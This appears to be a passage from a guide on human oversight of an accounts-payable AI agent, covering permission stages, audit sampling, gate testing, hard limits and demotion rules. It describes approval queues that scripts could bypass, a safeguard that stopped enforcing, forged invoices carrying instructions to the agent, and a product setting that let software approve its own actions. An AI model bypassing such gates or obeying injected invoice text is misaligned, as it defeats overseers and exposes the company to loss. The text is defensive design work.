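| Reading invoices | The clerk compares 300 readings, one per supplier, with stored invoices. No sign-off: the agent gets no live invoices. | The clerk corrects each reading beside its invoice. No answer: it stays a draft. | The clerk approves each day's batch, seeing the invoices and any totals that don't add up. No answer: the readings stay out of the ledger. | The bookkeeper audits 40 readings a month against the invoices. No audit: batch approval returns. |
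| Editing ledger entries | The bookkeeper compares entries in a copied ledger with those the clerks made. No sign-off: the agent can't reach the live ledger. | The clerk compares each draft with the invoice and posts it herself. No answer: nobody posts it. | The bookkeeper approves each batch, seeing the invoices, orders and chosen accounts. No answer in two days: it goes to the finance manager and stays unposted. | The bookkeeper audits 40 entries against invoices and orders before the accounts close. No audit: the month stays open and approval returns. |
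| Paying known suppliers | The finance manager examines dummy payments, including duplicates, beside their invoices. No sign-off: the agent gets no bank access. | The finance manager reads a proposed list with orders and delivery notes, and pays the suppliers herself. No answer: no money leaves. | The finance manager approves each payment, seeing the invoice, order, delivery note, account number and earlier payments. No answer in a day: it goes to her deputy and stays blocked. | She approves payments above £5,000 on the same evidence; an auditor examines 1% of the rest. No approval: blocked. No audit: the limit falls to £500. |
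| Changing bank details | The clerk examines the agent's response to genuine and forged letters. No sign-off: the agent can't handle requests. | The clerk calls the supplier on the old number and makes the change herself. No answer: the old details stay and software holds that supplier's payments. | The clerk calls; the finance manager sees the letter, the number and the name of whoever answered, then approves. No answer: as at the advise stage. | Not available. The agent stays at "act with approval". |

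The agent can be at different stages in different rows. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating companies' agents, has similar stages and recommends that most companies start with agents that only advise or that need approval before acting.

Blocking a payment when nobody answers can cost more than sending it. At the error rate and loss assumed earlier, sending one unchecked costs an average of £4, while a supplier might charge £50 for late payment. But if the software released payments whenever nobody answered, someone could send forged invoices in August, when the finance manager is on holiday. Giving her deputy the same access and training would be safer.

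### What the checks cost

Suppose the wholesaler grows until it makes 10,000 payments a month, 300 of them above the £5,000 limit.

| Arrangement | Work each month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | 10,000 payments at 1 minute | 167 |
| Approve large payments and audit 1% of the rest | 300 payments at 5 minutes, plus 97 audits at 10 minutes | 41 |

The company saves about 126 hours a month, and the finance manager spends five times as long on each large payment. At the £30 an hour assumed earlier for the clerk's time, those hours are worth about £3,800.

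A larger audit could use up the saving. Bara suggests that teams without past data start by sampling 20% of an agent's work. For these payments, that would mean 1,940 audits taking 323 hours, almost twice as long as approving everything. Auditing more than about 9% would take longer than approving every payment. A 20% sample is more practical for the ledger, where comparing an entry with its invoice might take one minute. Sampling 20% of 2,000 entries would then take less than seven hours.

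The 1% audit misses most errors. If 1% of the 9,700 smaller payments are faulty, 97 faulty payments go out each month. The auditor examines 97 payments, and the chance that her sample contains at least one faulty payment is

1 − 0.99⁹⁷ ≈ 62%

In more than a third of months, she would see nothing wrong. Even when she found one faulty payment, about 96 others would already have gone out. At £2,000 each, the 97 faults would cost the company £194,000, about fifty times what it saves in staff time.

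The arrangement therefore makes sense only if the agent's record has already ruled out such a high fault rate, as the 3,300 clean payments suggested earlier for promotion would. After that, the audit mainly helps detect sudden deterioration.

| Share of payments that are faulty | Chance that 97 samples contain at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18% |
| 1% | 62% |
| 5% | 99% |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only 60% of them, her chance of finding one at the 1% rate falls from 62% to 44%. Over three months of audits, the chance that the sample contains a fault rises to 95%, but by then 291 faulty payments have gone out. Software should therefore compare every invoice number with past payments to catch duplicates, and the auditor should look for faults that no simple rule describes, such as a delivery note for goods that never arrived.

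### Testing whether a gate works

A gate is a point where an action can't continue until a person decides. The map has many gates, but a name in a cell doesn't show that the person can stop anything. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that someone overseeing an AI system needs four things: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation to know when and how to act, enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out, and the intention to do the job properly.

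Their argument draws on philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. They did not run an experiment to test whether people who meet all four conditions catch more errors. But each condition rules out one way a check can fail, and the company can verify that the condition is met.

| Condition | Test of the payment gate | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Reject a £1 test payment, then try to send it by every other route | The £1 leaves the account |
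| Access to evidence | Ask the finance manager whether the company has already paid a certain invoice | She can't find out from the approval screen |
| Freedom to judge | Time her on the busiest day and ask what happens when she refuses | She gets 40 payments ten minutes before the bank's deadline |
| Intention to do the job | Ask what she is checking for, then plant dummy payments | She thinks she is only confirming that there is enough cash |

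Jarmak built an approval queue that failed the test of power. It was supposed to hold certain actions until a person decided on them, but when components were missing, scripts could bypass it and run anyway. The system also didn't properly validate the commands it constructed, so the command that ran might not have been the one a person had approved. Anyone who looked only at the queue would have seen proposals and decisions, and might have concluded that it worked.

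A second safeguard of Jarmak's failed in a similar way. It was meant to keep an agent from changing code until someone could reproduce the fault, but it stopped enforcing this when a program it needed was missing. Two cases from one person's systems don't show how common such failures are, but they show why the wholesaler should test its own gates by deliberately breaking them.

Jarmak recommends doing this in a contained environment. At the wholesaler, someone would connect the payment tool to a dummy bank, switch off the approval server, the supplier file and the login service one at a time, and have the agent try to pay each time. The tester would also let an approval expire, and change an amount from £10 to £11 after the finance manager had approved it. After each test, the tester should check the dummy bank's balance, because the approval screen might show "rejected" even though the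 money has left. The people named in the map should use their own logins, since an administrator may be able to cancel a payment when the finance manager can't.

An approver who can't affect the result may also pay less attention. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less responsible for causing its crash, than people who had a meaningful choice. The study measured how people felt, so it doesn't show that those without a choice would have missed more errors.

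Freedom to judge is harder to test because the pressure may come from outside the software. Reviewing forty payments in ten minutes leaves the finance manager 15 seconds for each. She may also have a conflict of interest if her bonus depends on paying suppliers early. She may approve too readily if only refusals need a written explanation, as Sterz and colleagues warn. The wholesaler could ask for a short reason for refusals and for a random tenth of approvals, so that approving isn't always less work.

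Some of this evidence can come from ordinary records. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) measures how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject a proposal and how often they open the supporting evidence. If the finance manager approves 60 large payments without opening an invoice, the company doesn't need a dummy payment to know she isn't using the invoices. If she opens every invoice, the company still needs a dummy payment, because she may not have compared the invoices with the payments.

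### Enforcing limits outside the model

The company could write "never pay more than £5,000 without approval" in the agent's instructions. But the agent reads those instructions along with invoices from strangers, and a forged invoice might contain a different instruction. The agent might also make a mistake. If the payment service refuses any payment above £5,000 that lacks a recorded approval, the limit holds whatever the agent tries to do.

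*Mandato* (2026) describes software that works this way. The software compares each requested action with signed permissions and with quotas, such as how many payments the agent has left. Fixed rules then allow the action, send it to a person or refuse it, without using a language model. AWS likewise advises against relying on a language model to rate an action's risk if the model reads the same untrusted documents as the agent. The model's rating can be one input, but fixed rules should determine the outcome.

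For the wholesaler's smaller payments, the rules would confirm that the supplier is on file, the bank details haven't changed recently, the amount matches an order and a delivery note, and the invoice hasn't already been paid. These rules can't detect a fake delivery note. An automatic check that uses a model may flag something odd about the note, so the company can let that check block payments that pass the rules, but should never let it override a refusal.

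A person also needs to be able to change the permissions later. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users influence what an agent may do. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Twelve of the 21 enforced their policies by fixed rules or by asking the user. None had a formal proof that its enforcement worked correctly.

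They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These were generally better at letting users revise permissions, with serious exceptions. Users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, couldn't withdraw access to a folder within the app once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when the user returned to them. In the Claude chatbot, a setting called "Needs approval" sometimes let the software approve its own actions, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. Products change quickly, so the wholesaler should repeat these tests on any agent it buys by granting a permission, revoking it, and checking whether the agent can still use it.

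Even if revocation works, it may come too late. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. The finance manager can stop a payment in the queue, but she can't recall information the agent has already emailed to a supplier.

The company could shorten the delay by giving the agent a login that expires after about five minutes, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests, though each renewal would slow the agent. But an agent that made one £5,000 payment a second could still send £1.5 million before its login expired. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting the number of operations instead, since there is often no quick way to revoke permissions that one agent has passed to another. If each login allowed ten payments,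 the agent could send at most £50,000 with it. The company would also need a daily cap, or the agent could keep renewing the login. The wholesaler makes about 100 payments on a working day, so a cap of 150 would rarely delay a genuine one.

A cap can fail when several agents share it. Suppose £5,000 of the day's allowance remains and two copies of the accounts agent each try to pay £4,000. If both check the allowance before either pays, they will spend £8,000 between them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* therefore recommends checking and reserving the amount in a single step. The payment service would reserve £4,000 for the first request and refuse the second. It should also refuse payments if it can't reach the list of current permissions, a safeguard included in *Mandato*. Otherwise, an agent could keep using a revoked permission while the connection was down.

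### When to lower the agent's permission level

The company should write its demotion rules before it promotes the agent, because afterward staff will have taken on other work and may be reluctant to bring the old checks back. The rules below are also an illustration.

| Event | What changes | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to a forged account, or the agent gets round a limit | All payments and supplier changes stop | Any member of the accounts team, or software | At once |
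| Six or more smaller payments in a month prove wrong | All payments need approval | Software that counts confirmed errors | The same day |
| The agent's model changes | Readings and payments need approval until the agent passes a rerun of stored invoices | Software that records the version | Before the next live payment |
| The finance manager approves more than half of the dummy payments | Her deputy also has to approve large payments | The finance director | The next working day |
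| The monthly audit is a week late | The £5,000 limit falls to £500 | Software | The same day |

Bara lets any team member demote the agent without formal approval, and *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) has software lower the agent's level automatically when quality falls. Raising the level again requires new evidence and a person's authorisation. A junior clerk can therefore stop the agent, but only the finance director can restart it.

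Someone might stop the agent needlessly, perhaps because they misread a bank statement. With 100 payments a day, going back to approval for a day adds about 75 minutes of work. That small amount of work is worth accepting to make it easy to stop an agent that might be sending money to a forger.

Frequent false alarms would still be a nuisance, so the company shouldn't demote the agent after every wrong payment. Suppose the promoted agent makes two wrong payments a month on average. If three or more in a month triggered demotion, the agent would lose its permission in about a third of months without getting worse. With a threshold of six, this would happen about once in five years. If the average rose to ten a month, the same threshold would catch the change in the first month about 93% of the time, provided people found the errors. Bara instead requires the error rate to exceed its threshold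 in two consecutive periods, which also reduces false alarms but lets a faulty agent continue for longer.

*ARC* (2026), a framework for robots, suspends a robot automatically after a near miss. *R-BED* (2026), which covers AI systems more generally, calls for repairs after repeated near misses and stops the system only for more serious events. *ARC*'s stricter rule makes sense for a robot that nearly hits someone. But if the clerk's telephone call exposes a forged letter that the agent had accepted, suspending the agent's payments would add little protection, because the check has worked and changes of bank details already need approval. The company should still find out why the agent accepted the letter.

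Staff shortages need a different response. Bara demotes an agent immediately if the team can't carry out the required checks. For a company with 10,000 payments a month, this could worsen the shortage, because going back to approval raises the work from 41 hours to 167. The illustrative rule lowers the limit to £500 instead. If that still leaves too much work, the company can have the agent pay only the invoices due that week. *R-BED* treats overloaded reviewers as a reason to escalate, because a warning doesn't count as monitoring if nobody reads it.

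Corrections can also increase without the agent getting worse. Weber and Taneja distinguish a decline in the agent's performance from a change in how people do the work and a change in how they judge it. Suppose the wholesaler decides in May to record delivery charges in a separate account. The bookkeeper will correct dozens of entries that would have been right in April. The company should update the agent's instructions and start a new record for those entries, but it has no reason to distrust the agent's payments.

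*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft already uses automatic demotion in its cloud network, where agents diagnose and repair faults in equipment such as routers and switches. If too many repairs fail in one category, the software lowers the agent's permission level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. When engineers often override the agent, the software starts a review.

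Malik, who works for Microsoft, reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without human intervention and take unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which affected customers. This is useful evidence that a large company can run such a system. But Malik doesn't report the thresholds, how often the software demoted an agent or whether it did so in time. A router repair is easier to undo than a payment, because the software saves the old settings first.

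### One promotion and one demotion

In March, the wholesaler's agent reads invoices and posts ledger entries within limits, but the finance manager approves all 2,000 payments a month. By April, the agent has proposed 3,300 payments that she approved without correction, and suppliers' statements have confirmed them all. The finance director signs a promotion that lets the agent make payments of up to £5,000.

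Only 99 of the payments in that record, about 3%, were above £5,000. The true error rate for those payments could still be about 3%, so the record doesn't justify removing approval for them, even without considering the larger losses. The finance manager now approves 60 payments a month and the auditor examines about 19 others. Together they spend about 8 hours on this, down from 33.

The promotion also makes the check for bank details more important. In March, the finance manager saw the account number on every payment and might have noticed a strange one. After the promotion, nobody sees it on most payments. So before the promotion takes effect, the company plants a forged letter to test whether the clerk makes the call and uses the old number.

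In June, the agent's provider replaces the model overnight. Software detects the change and, before the bank opens, again requires approval for readings and payments. It then has the agent reread 3,000 stored invoices. The old version got every total right, but the new one gets 21 wrong. At that rate, about 14 of a month's 2,000 invoices would have the wrong amount. The new version still chooses the same ledger accounts, so the agent can continue posting entries once the clerk has approved the readings.

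| Action class | March | After the April promotion | After the June demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | Within limits, monthly audit | No change | With approval, in daily batches |
| Editing ledger entries | Within limits, monthly audit | No change | No change, but uses only approved readings |
| Paying known suppliers | With approval, every payment | Within limits up to £5,000; approval above | With approval, every payment |
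| Changing bank details | With approval, after a telephone call | No change | No change |

The payments take 33 hours a month again, and the clerk needs another 17 hours to approve the readings at half a minute each. Together these add about two hours of work a day, so the company needs to decide in advance who will do it. The 40 payments that were waiting in the queue when the model changed go to the finance manager, even though the agent was allowed to make them the day before.

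If the provider can restore the old version, the company reruns the stored invoices. Someone who did not arrange the repair checks the results, as *R-BED* recommends for high-consequence uses, and the finance director can then restore the April permissions. If the old version is no longer available, the agent must build a new record of clean payments before it can be promoted again.

If the software had detected the new version a day late, the agent would already have made about 100 payments, and a 1% audit would have covered only one of them. The bookkeeper should check all 100, starting with the largest, and call the bank about any wrong payment as soon as she finds it. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 17 hours.
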